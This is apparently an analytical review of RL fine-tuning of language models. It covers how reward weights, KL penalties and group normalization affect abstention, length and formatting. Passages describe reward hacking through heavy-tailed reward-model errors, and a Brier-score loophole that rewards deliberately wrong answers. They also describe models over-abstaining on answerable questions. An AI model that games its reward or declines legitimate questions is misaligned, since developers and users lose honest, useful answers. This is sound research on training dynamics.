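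The two excluded combinations, in which length ran away, both raised the reward weight on summaries and lowered the weight on headers. Two other combinations raised the weight on summaries by the same intended amount but also raised the weight on headers, and their length did not run away. Because each weight had only two levels, the experiment can't show whether a small further change in the header weight would have triggered the runaway or whether length would have grown steadily. With the two excluded combinations added back, the covariance forecast was as good as before, at 83%, while the reward-weight forecast fell to 15%.

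The forecast also worked on more realistic edits. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, the forecast predicted all seven consistent directions and explained 66% of the size of the changes, without refitting. For a set of GRPO runs, they divided rewards by their spread within each prompt, and the forecast then got all 22 directions right and explained 75% of the size.

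Predicting whether an edit would improve the responses was harder. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the reward model's score and the score from stronger judges, which grows when a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by steps 160 to 200 the correlation had fallen to −0.77. A developer who compared these edits in short trial runs would have ranked them in mostly reverse order, although the three replacement reward models kept their ranking.

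### Training stops short of the best policy

If training reached the best policy, a small change in a reward weight would shift a feature by its covariance with the change in reward, divided by the penalty coefficient β. At β = 0.005, the shift would be 200 times the covariance. After 200 training steps, the fitted multipliers were 41 to 49, so the policies had made only about a quarter of the predicted change.

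One possible reason is that 200 steps were too few. Near the starting point, the penalty has almost no effect, so the reward and the learning rate set how fast the policy moves. The penalty grows stronger as the policy moves away, and the change should level off when the penalty balances the reward. A smaller β should leave the initial speed unchanged but make the policy travel farther and take longer to settle.

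To check this, Wang and colleagues increased the reward penalties for headers and list markers and trained for 400 steps at three values of β. They ran each condition from three starting policies, included a placebo, and fitted a curve that levels off exponentially.

| β | Final increase in formatting elements per response | Steps to cover 63% of the increase | Initial increase per step |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
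| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial speed hardly depended on β, as expected, and the responses leveled off, so stopping too early can't be the whole explanation. But cutting β to a quarter made the final increase only 1.9 times as large, when it should have been four times as large.

Wang and colleagues suggest that something in the training process acts like an extra penalty, so the policy behaves as if the coefficient were β + 0.0065. Limits on the size of each update might have this effect. If the same extra term applied to the comply-or-refuse chatbot, the transition width at β = 0.005 would be 0.025 instead of 0.011, and it would still be 0.014 at β = 0. The rewards in the two cases are on different scales, so these numbers only illustrate the idea.

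The extra penalty did not appear consistently. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues either raised or lowered the formatting weights by the same intended amount, again at three values of β. They found a smaller extra penalty of 0.0029 after the increase and none after the decrease. With the lowered weights, the policy came close to the predicted optimum at β = 0.02. At β = 0.00125, however, it first added a little formatting, then after about 150 steps began to remove it quickly while its responses grew longer, until every response hit the length limit.

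Part of the difficulty is that the covariance changes as the policy moves. When Wang and colleagues measured it again after 400 steps, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at β = 0.02 but reversed at β = 0.005, where the reward model meant to discourage formatting now encouraged it relative to the placebo. They do not know why. They recommend remeasuring the covariance partway through training, particularly after an edit that lowers the reward for something the model does often.

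So the transition-width formula is a good guide to the switch's width at the objective's optimum, but training may not reach that optimum. Incomplete training tends to make the switch wider than the formula predicts, and the runaway at β = 0.00125 shows that a run can also leave the range where the formula is meaningful.

Group normalization can prevent the KL penalty from softening the switch if the algorithm normalizes only the reward and applies the penalty afterward. If a response's scores depend only on whether it complies or refuses, w affects the advantages only by determining which behavior earns the higher reward, so w = 0.51 and w = 0.9 give identical training. The chatbot's behavior then jumps at w = 0.5 whatever β is.

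In practice, scores vary among complying responses and among refusals, which makes the switch continuous again. But if the weighted reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each type, normalization multiplies the rewards by about 10 near the switch, which has the same effect as lowering β from 0.05 to 0.005. Wang and colleagues included the penalty in the reward before normalizing, so normalization scaled the reward and the penalty together in their GRPO runs.

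### When the penalty is too weak

The penalty became standard partly because training without one can ruin a model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that maximizing reward alone collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove.

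*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the best policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy could give. The policy does, but that probability can be too small to matter. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two responses that started out equally likely more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, which in practice would never be sampled.

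Talk of a "critical β" can also suggest a jump where the mathematics has none. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) describes a critical value below which a model collapses toward the target that its reward favors. The model in question generates points in a continuous space instead of text, and the reference policy puts them in clusters. According to the paper's formula for the best policy, each cluster's center moves toward the target by the fraction

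$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \beta/(2\lambda)}$$

where σ₀² is the variance of a cluster and λ is the weight on the reward. The fraction passes one half at β = 2λσ₀² and varies smoothly on both sides, so a threshold in β marks a point on a continuous curve.

A network that cannot represent the best policy may collapse much further than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, but the model chooses each symbol using only the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last.

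At β = 0.5, the trained model gave 37% of its probability to its most common sequence, 000, and spread the rest over many others. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% to 000, 111 and 222 together, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. The unrestricted best policy would have kept all nine correct sequences in their original proportions. The model also collapsed at small β when it could see both earlier symbols and therefore represent that policy, so gradient descent can cause collapse even without the restriction.

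Larger experiments that vary β are less informative. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models at several values of β to summarize posts and reply in conversations, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and a new method of their own. They plotted each model's final reward against its KL divergence from the starting model. The curves look smooth, but they had applied a smoothing filter, and even then the reward sometimes fell as the divergence grew, which they attribute to noise. A jump would appear on such a plot as a gap between points, which the smoothing would hide.

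How far a model should move from its starting point also depends on how good its reward is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied policies trained on imperfect reward models. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), they found that performance by the true standard starts to fall once the KL divergence grows too large. This is a good reason to limit the divergence, but a small divergence does not guarantee that the model still behaves well.

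Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail badly if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a response with a mistaken reward of 1,000. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand gains about 1 point of average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006 nats. If the chance of an error falls with the square of its size, a policy can gain the same point by using errors of a million instead, with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. The quality of nearly all its responses is unchanged, so the policy earns a high reward without any real improvement.

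The formula for the best policy also fails here. With a heavy-tailed reward, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy is infinite for every β, so Z is infinite and there is no best policy that could change smoothly with w. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, as long as true quality has no upper limit. They doubt that the errors are independent of true quality in practice.

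The two reward models tested looked mostly light-tailed. The tests also included a search for strings of text that would earn extreme rewards from the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. Using the best string in 1% of responses would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so the penalty would have easily outweighed the gain. Future reward models could have heavier tails, but a developer can rule out this failure by capping the reward.

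## What happens when the reward for declining to answer is raised?

Language models often guess when they don't know an answer, partly because most training gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same reward. Developers can change this by rewarding abstention separately. TruthRL, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2025, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If we replace the 0 with an adjustable reward r, abstaining scores r + 1 points more than a wrong answer. This difference acts as a weight on caution, and it is zero when r = −1.

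A model that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average by answering. Abstaining always earns r. The best policy therefore answers when

$$p > \frac{r+1}{2}$$

This cutoff is Chow's threshold, named after C. K. Chow, who wrote in 1970 about when a recognition system should reject an input. Many papers fix the abstention reward at 0 and vary λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, which makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ).

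As r rises from −1 to −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0, the chance of being right above which the model should answer rises from 0% to 5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%. Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, should therefore fall in steps. If the model's chances of being right were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, coverage would fall from 100% to 95%, 87.5%, 75% and 50%. A weak KL penalty hardly changes this, since at β = 0.001 the model switches from answering a question to declining it over a range of r only about 0.004 wide.

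Models don't follow the rule just because a prompt states it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with prompts that stated the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 50% to 99%, but the models almost never abstained at any penalty. Developers who want a model to follow the rule have to train it to do so.

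### A sweep over five abstention rewards

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used TruthRL to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each combination of the five values of r and three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). Every run used GRPO with five sampled responses per question and β = 0.001.

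At r = −1, the models answered nearly everything. At r = −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly on all three datasets. Raising r further to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 changed coverage only a little and did not always lower it.

The exact coverage figures for the higher values come from the team's main experiments, which also included r = 0.5.

| r | Chow's threshold | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
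| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at these three values. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased.

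Part of the drop at −0.9, though probably not all of it, could be correct behavior. If a model has almost no chance on half the questions, it should decline that half as soon as the threshold reaches 5%. However, averaged over the nine combinations, the starting models had correctly answered about 16% of the questions that the models trained at r = 0 declined. If the models trained at −0.9 declined much the same questions, many of those were worth answering.

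At r = 0.5, the models clearly missed the best policy, which is to answer only when at least 75% likely to be right. Under that policy, no more than a quarter of a model's answers should be wrong, but 38% of Qwen2.5's answers on Natural Questions were. Each answer earned about 0.25 points on average, while abstaining would have earned 0.5. In six of the nine combinations, the model would have scored higher by declining every test question.

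### How one gate can close on every question

To explain why trained models lose control of coverage, Zhang and colleagues point to a theory from August 2026. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, treat the choice to answer as a gate. Let v be the log-odds of answering, so that the model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and let v₀ be the log-odds in the starting model. If answering a question is worth m points on average and abstaining is worth 0, training pushes v by

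$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\,\big]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty, which pulls the gate back toward its starting position. Both are multiplied by σ′(v), which equals the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining. This saturation factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The reward and the penalty therefore both have less effect on the gate as answers become rare.

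The penalty can't rule out a model that never answers either, because the penalty for never answering is limited. For a model that starts out answering 88% of the time, never answering gives a KL divergence of about 2.1 nats. At β = 0.001, that subtracts about 0.002 points of reward.

If each question had its own gate, the factor would only slow training down. The brackets would still reach zero at v₀ + m/β, which is the KL-penalized optimum, and with a small β the model would roughly follow Chow's rule. The trouble starts when questions share a gate. Che and colleagues study one with the form

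$$v = c_4\,\phi + c_0$$

where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1 that differs between questions, and c₀ is the same for all of them. If answering loses points on most questions, training lowers c₀. This closes the gate on the hard questions, but also on the easy ones. The model could still learn to separate the two by adjusting the other parameters, but by then it hardly ever answers, so it learns very slowly.

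The average reward starts below zero because the model makes many mistakes. It then rises toward zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress on a training plot.

Che and colleagues prove that, in the class of models they analyze, the collapse needs three conditions. First, answering everything must lose points on average, which means the model's average accuracy is below Chow's threshold. Second, the questions must share a gate whose confidence signal is bounded. Third, abstaining must be a separate action that the model chooses during training. Even when all three conditions hold, the gate can eventually reopen, though this may take far longer than anyone would train the model.

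One of their simulations has two equally common types of question, which the model gets right 90% and 20% of the time. At a penalty of 4.5, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 82%, a model with a strong confidence signal would do best by answering 47% of questions, but the trained gate answered none after 10,000 units of training time.

The simulations also show an abrupt change as the penalty rises. With a penalty of 3.5 or less, the gate was answering some questions by time 10. With a penalty of 4 and a confidence signal of medium quality, it answered none until about time 21,000. Chow's threshold rises only from 78% to 80% between those two penalties, but a developer who stopped training at time 10,000 would get a model that answers some questions at the lower penalty and none at the higher one.

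### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues then trained full language models with a penalty of 4.5. The mixture was 80% hard questions (15% to 35% accuracy) and 20% easy ones (at least 90% accuracy). The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, which committed it to answering or refusing. The training algorithm did not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so group normalization can't have caused the results.

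The researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 easy questions that it had not trained on. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten steps. The model could still answer correctly, and when forced to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training.

A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL penalty, and the median stayed at 100%. So the reward signal from the hard questions had closed the gate on the easy ones. By the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed batch of questions was zero for the collapsed model and 108 for the control. The collapsed model's gradient from the KL penalty on the gate was also almost zero.

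The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 also collapsed within ten steps and answered about 0.01% of the time for roughly 6,000 steps. It started answering again between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median probability of answering was back to 100%, but the mean was only 65%, so the model still declined many easy questions. This was a single run, but the theory predicts such a late recovery.

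The theorems do not cover ordinary transformers, which use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. They also exclude gates that read an unbounded signal from the network's hidden state, which Che and colleagues expect to avoid the collapse. The collapse occurred in the two Qwen models, which are ordinary transformers, so it can happen outside the class covered by the proofs. But the researchers built the question mixture to meet the first condition and required the models to choose explicitly at the first token whether to answer. They did not test refusals in free-form text, and both models come from one family.

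The theory does not fit the sweep over r very well. At r = −0.9, the threshold is only 5%, and Qwen2.5-7B answers far more than 5% of Natural Questions correctly. Even the model trained at r = 0, which declined half of the questions, answered 30% of the full set correctly. Answering everything therefore beats declining everything at r = −0.9, so the first condition fails where coverage dropped. At r = 0, the condition probably holds on Natural Questions because this model's accuracy is below 50%, but coverage settled near 51% instead of falling toward zero.

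### Why −0.9 and 0 can push equally hard

Group normalization offers a better explanation of the sweep, because it can cancel a weight. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, it cancels the size of the reward gap between them, which is 0.1 at r = −0.9 and 1 at r = 0. The advantage of each abstention is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of wrong answers}}{\text{number of abstentions}}}$$

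and r has dropped out. In a group of five with four wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of 2 and each wrong answer has −0.5, whether r is −0.9 or 0. At r = −1 all five rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. The push toward abstaining is absent at −1 and at full strength at −0.9, and it would be at full strength at −0.999 too, apart from the tiny constant that most implementations add to the standard deviation.

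In groups that also contain a correct answer, r still matters. With one correct answer, three wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is −0.40 at r = −0.9 and 0.5 at r = 0. The table shows the accuracy at which training pushes equally toward answering and abstaining, averaged over every combination of right and wrong answers in groups of five, treating the answers as independent.

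| r | Chow's threshold | Threshold with four answers and one abstention | Threshold with one answer and four abstentions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.9 | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| −0.75 | 12.5% | 33% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With normalization, raising the reward for declining from −1 to −0.9 moves the threshold from 0% to between 30% and 50%, depending on how often the model already abstains. The next three steps together add at most 20 percentage points. This matches the sweep, in which a large drop in coverage is followed by very little change.

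Zhang and colleagues do not apply this calculation to the sweep, so doing so here is an inference. Two further runs would test it. If normalization is the cause, a run at r = −0.99 should have nearly the same coverage as the run at −0.9, even though a rational policy would decline only questions it has less than a 0.5% chance of answering correctly. Training at −0.9 without dividing by the standard deviation should then restore most of the lost coverage.

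A proof and an experiment by Che and colleagues support the mechanism. The proof establishes the last column of the table for groups of any size. When a group contains a single answer, the answer's advantage depends only on whether it is right, so every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. In the experiment, they trained a small gate on a frozen model's confidence signal, and penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect once answers were rare enough.

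*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found a similar effect in agents that rarely succeed at long tasks. When every attempt in a group fails, normalization turns tiny differences in a secondary reward into full-size training signals. Removing only the division by the standard deviation made training harmless instead of catastrophic.

The same loss of information can also make a model answer too often. At a penalty of 4.5, it should decline any question on which it is less than 82% likely to be right. But once answers are rare, normalization pushes it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. On questions between these two thresholds, Che and colleagues predict that the model will settle at about one answer per group, so the number of samples per question, rather than the penalty, sets the abstention rate.

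### The abstention trap

The effect of raising the abstention reward depends on how many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted the groups that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Among groups that mixed abstentions with other responses, those with no correct answer were the most common. They point out that any abstention reward above the wrong-answer reward gives abstentions a positive advantage in such groups. They call the result an "abstention trap" because a model that always abstains gets identical rewards within each group and stops learning.

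They then trained Llama with TruthRL's rewards at three batch sizes. Accuracy dropped early in training each time. With 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on every question, while the drops were milder with batches of 128 and 256. The rewards were the same in all three runs, so the reward alone did not determine how the model behaved at the end of training.

In their main results, Gao and colleagues got 17% coverage after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, dataset and rewards and got 51%. The teams used different prompts, judges and amounts of data, and these or other training choices affected coverage far more than changing r from −0.5 to 0.5 did.

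KARL avoids the trap by changing the reward for each group of sampled answers. If at least one answer in the group is correct, abstaining gets a reward of −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining gets 1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions instead use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with only wrong answers and abstentions provide no training signal. The second stage uses KARL's reward on every question. On Natural Questions, Llama trained this way was right on 42.7% of questions and wrong on 16.7%, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under TruthRL's rewards.

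KARL has an abrupt change of its own. Gao and colleagues varied the share of first-stage questions that used the plain reward.

| Share with plain reward | Final abstention rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 35.5% |
| 50% | 40.6% |
| 75% | 47.0% |
| 100% | 0.0% |

At 100%, the model stopped abstaining during the first stage. In the second stage, it never produced an abstention for the algorithm to reward, so it couldn't relearn the behavior. This is the abstention trap in reverse. The experiment included no values between 75% and 100%, so the change could be gradual over that range or happen only at the very end, once the last few questions that reward abstention are gone.

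### Runs that kept answering

Raising the penalty for errors does not always make a model stop answering. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with TruthRL's rewards, and neither stopped answering. On a set of math word problems, some of which lacked the information needed to solve them, the trained Llama model declined to answer 65.5% of the unanswerable ones, and 99.2% of its abstentions were justified. But training lasted only 20 steps on 656 questions, so this is weak evidence about longer runs.

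Pan and colleagues also propose a change to the algorithm. If a developer adjusts the abstention reward before normalization, the group's mean and standard deviation change, which also changes the advantages of correct answers. TIAR leaves the rewards at 1, 0 and −1 and changes the advantage of abstentions afterward, adding

$$k\,(1-2\hat p)$$

where p̂ is the share of correct answers among those in the group and k sets the strength. Abstaining therefore becomes more attractive on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

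Accuracy did not change smoothly with the strength k either. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, Llama's accuracy was 54% at k = 0, 37% at 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. Pan and colleagues describe the result at 0.3 as a collapse, but with only one run at each setting, it could just as well be a bad run.

A model can also improve quickly enough to make answering worthwhile despite a higher penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math problems. The model was right 70% of the time at the start, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34. Below that penalty, the model kept answering. With a penalty 25% higher, answering lost points at first, but the model's accuracy passed the new break-even threshold of 75% within 40 steps, and it still answered 94% of the time at the end.

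At four times the break-even penalty, the accuracy threshold was 90%. The model reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs, and it stopped answering within 80 steps. So the penalty's size mattered, but behavior changed only at a penalty well above the one calculated from the starting model. The penalty at which behavior changes depends on how fast the model improves compared with how fast it learns to abstain.

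*Abstain-R1* (2026) shows more clearly that reward weights can control how often a model declines to answer. It trained a model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and varied the penalty for declining an answerable one. With no penalty, the model declined many questions it could have answered. Raising the penalty to 0.5 and then to 1 reduced these false refusals at each step and raised accuracy, and the model was still good at declining unanswerable questions. The method needs labels showing which questions are answerable, and these help only with questions that nobody could answer, not with those whose answers a particular model doesn't know.

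### Setting the threshold after training

Che and colleagues propose taking the abstention decision out of training. Their model answers every question and also reports its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold at deployment and withholds any answer whose confidence is below it. The training reward is

$$\alpha \times \text{correct} + 1 - (\text{correct} - c)^2$$

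where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which makes honest reporting the best strategy. If the model is right 70% of the time, a report of 0.7 loses 0.21 points on average, while a report of 0.5 loses 0.25 and a report of 1 loses 0.3. Training pushes c toward the true probability q with a strength of 2(q − c). No saturation factor appears in this expression because the model always answers, so an easy question keeps providing a signal even if most other questions are hard.

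The first term is included because the Brier score alone would reward deliberately wrong answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, but it could score a perfect 1 by getting every such question wrong on purpose and reporting 0. Any α above 1 removes this incentive. With α = 2, which Che and colleagues used, the model averages 1.39 if it tries to answer correctly and reports 0.3, and still scores 1 if it answers wrong on purpose and reports 0.

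The researchers trained the same models on the same mixture with this reward and kept the deployment threshold at 82%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. The confidence estimates were the weak point, since at the start the smaller model's estimates exceeded the threshold on only 47% of a set of questions it answers correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers also read the confidence from the network's internal state with a simple classifier, so they have not shown that a model would learn to state its confidence accurately in words.

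The confidence reward has to keep varying with reported confidence below the deployment threshold. When Che and colleagues simulated a version that gave the same score to every report below 0.75, the learned confidence fell to 0.7499 and stayed there. A developer who builds the threshold into the reward this way can bring back the dead zone that the method is supposed to remove.

Zhang and colleagues recommend an even simpler separation. They train the model only for accuracy, with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and then fit a separate confidence estimator. Raising the estimator's threshold lowers coverage gradually, so the same model can make few errors for a medical company or give many answers for a trivia app. A model trained to abstain can't be adjusted as freely, because an added filter can withhold more answers but can't recover those the model already declines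 to give.

This flexibility comes with little loss of accuracy. To compare the methods fairly, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that their method had the same coverage as each TruthRL model. With a classifier on the network's internal state as the estimator, their method's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points, while TruthRL did slightly better on the other two models, by 0.3 points. TruthRL was about as good at picking which questions to decline as a filter that measures how much ten sampled answers disagree. The starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and on 84.6% of those that the filter withheld.

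In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let a model abstain while it is still reasoning. A small classifier estimates the chance that the current attempt will end in a correct answer, and the system stops when this estimate falls below the abstention reward. The reward therefore acts as a threshold that can be changed without further training. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition math problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. With the threshold set to stop 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for methods that made the decision at a fixed point.

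*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) takes an intermediate approach in which the model itself decides whether to answer. The prompt states how confident the model must be before answering, and the reward changes to match. Twelve training runs compare practicing each question at one confidence threshold with practicing it at several, and include a control in which the prompt changes but the reward does not. If a model learned to follow the stated threshold, developers could adjust what share of questions it answers by changing the prompt, which did not work with the frontier models in *Honesty over Accuracy*.

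## Why can a small length penalty end a model's reasoning?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often write far too much. In *PACE*, Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "8x + 9 = 23", which an ordinary model solves in about 50 tokens, while a reasoning model may use more than 1,000. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for length from the reward for a correct answer. A mild penalty should remove only the repetition, but in several experiments the model kept shortening its answers until it could no longer solve hard problems.

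### When half a solution is worth little

Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 20% of questions correctly with almost no reasoning, 40% with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and 85% with 2,000. With a penalty of λ points per 1,000 tokens, the three options score about 0.20, 0.40 − λ and 0.85 − 2λ. Reasoning for 2,000 tokens is best until λ reaches 0.325, and above that almost no reasoning is best. At the switch, both of these options score 0.20, while 1,000 tokens scores only 0.075. The middle option is never best because it incurs half the penalty of the longest one but brings less than a third of the improvement in accuracy.

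If the first 1,000 tokens instead raised accuracy to 65%, 1,000 tokens would be the best length for any λ between 0.20 and 0.45. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) analyzes this smoother case, in which the best length is where one more token raises accuracy by exactly as much as it raises the penalty. That rule works only where returns are diminishing, because where each token helps more than the one before, the same condition gives the worst length nearby.

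Questions differ in how much reasoning they need, so they also differ in their critical penalty. Feng and colleagues consider a question that takes at least L* tokens to solve. Solving it earns 1 − λL*, with λ now charged per token, and giving up at once earns 0, so solving it pays only if

$$\lambda < \frac{1}{L^*}$$

At a penalty of 0.0002 per token, a question that needs 4,000 tokens is worth solving, but not one that needs 10,000. The model should therefore give up on the hardest questions first, and its average response length can fall smoothly as it does.

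*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a harmless version of this, in which the model stopped thinking mostly on problems it could solve without a thinking section. Before training, the model wrote a separate thinking section for every question. Afterward, it did so for 26 of 1,319 grade-school problems, 162 of 500 problems from the harder MATH500 set, and all 30 AIME competition problems.

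A high enough length penalty also rewards a model for giving up accuracy to shorten its responses. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty of 0.005 per token, so 100 tokens subtracted half the reward for a correct answer. In 50 steps, the model's average response to grade-school problems shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. But its average reward, accuracy minus the length penalty, rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. Training increased the reward as intended, but the penalty weight was too high to preserve accuracy.

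### A boundary at zero?

A much smaller weight seemed to cause a collapse in the experiments of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps of GRPO, with 16 responses per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus for brevity of up to 0.3. The researchers then varied the weight on a separate length term for wrong answers, called b here, from 0 to 0.10. (They call it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

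The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500. The starting model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

| Step | b = 0, first run | b = 0, second run | b = 0.01 | b = 0.05 | b = 0.10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
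| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Every run with a nonzero weight on the length penalty collapsed, even at 0.01, which is a thirtieth of the weight on the bonus for correct answers. Lee and colleagues call this a "sharp phase boundary" and attribute the collapse to applying a length term of any size to wrong answers. But one of the two runs with zero weight also collapsed, and up to step 800 it is hard to tell apart from the run at 0.01.

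Five runs are too few to locate a boundary. Four collapsed, and the one survivor was a run at zero. Two of the five runs were at zero, so this had a 40% chance of happening even if b made no difference. Ten runs at zero and ten at 0.01 would probably distinguish a collapse rate of 50% from one near 100%, and would take about 960 GPU-hours at the researchers' figure of 48 per run. Even then, the boundary could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.01.

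Even the run that did not collapse lost accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. It scored 33.2% at step 1,200, down from 55.3% for the starting model. A run that Lee and colleagues count as collapsed, which penalized length in right and wrong answers alike, scored 32.5%.

In their wider tally, all eight methods that they classify as putting a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six others. This difference is larger, but the six include training on accuracy alone, with no reward for brevity, so the groups differ in more than their treatment of wrong answers.

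### An explanation with the wrong sign

The proposed cause is group normalization. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the gap between their rewards accounts for most of the standard deviation, so a small length term on wrong answers exerts only a weak, steady pressure. When all 16 answers are wrong, normalization cancels the weight b, as it did with the reward for abstaining, so b = 0.01 exerts as much pressure as b = 0.10. At b = 0 there is no pressure. Lee and colleagues calculate that on a question the model gets right 20% of the time, 2.8% of groups are entirely wrong.

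This would put the boundary exactly at zero, but it does not fit the reward they print. For a wrong answer, that reward is

$$-b\left(1-\frac{\text{length}}{L}\right)$$

where L is 8,192 tokens. At b = 0.1, a nearly empty wrong answer loses 0.1 points, one of 4,096 tokens loses 0.05, and one of 8,192 loses nothing. Longer wrong answers therefore score better. The analysis instead assumes a reward of −b × length, under which shorter ones score better, and the proof in the appendix depends on that direction. Either the printed formula has a sign error or the explanation is for a different reward.

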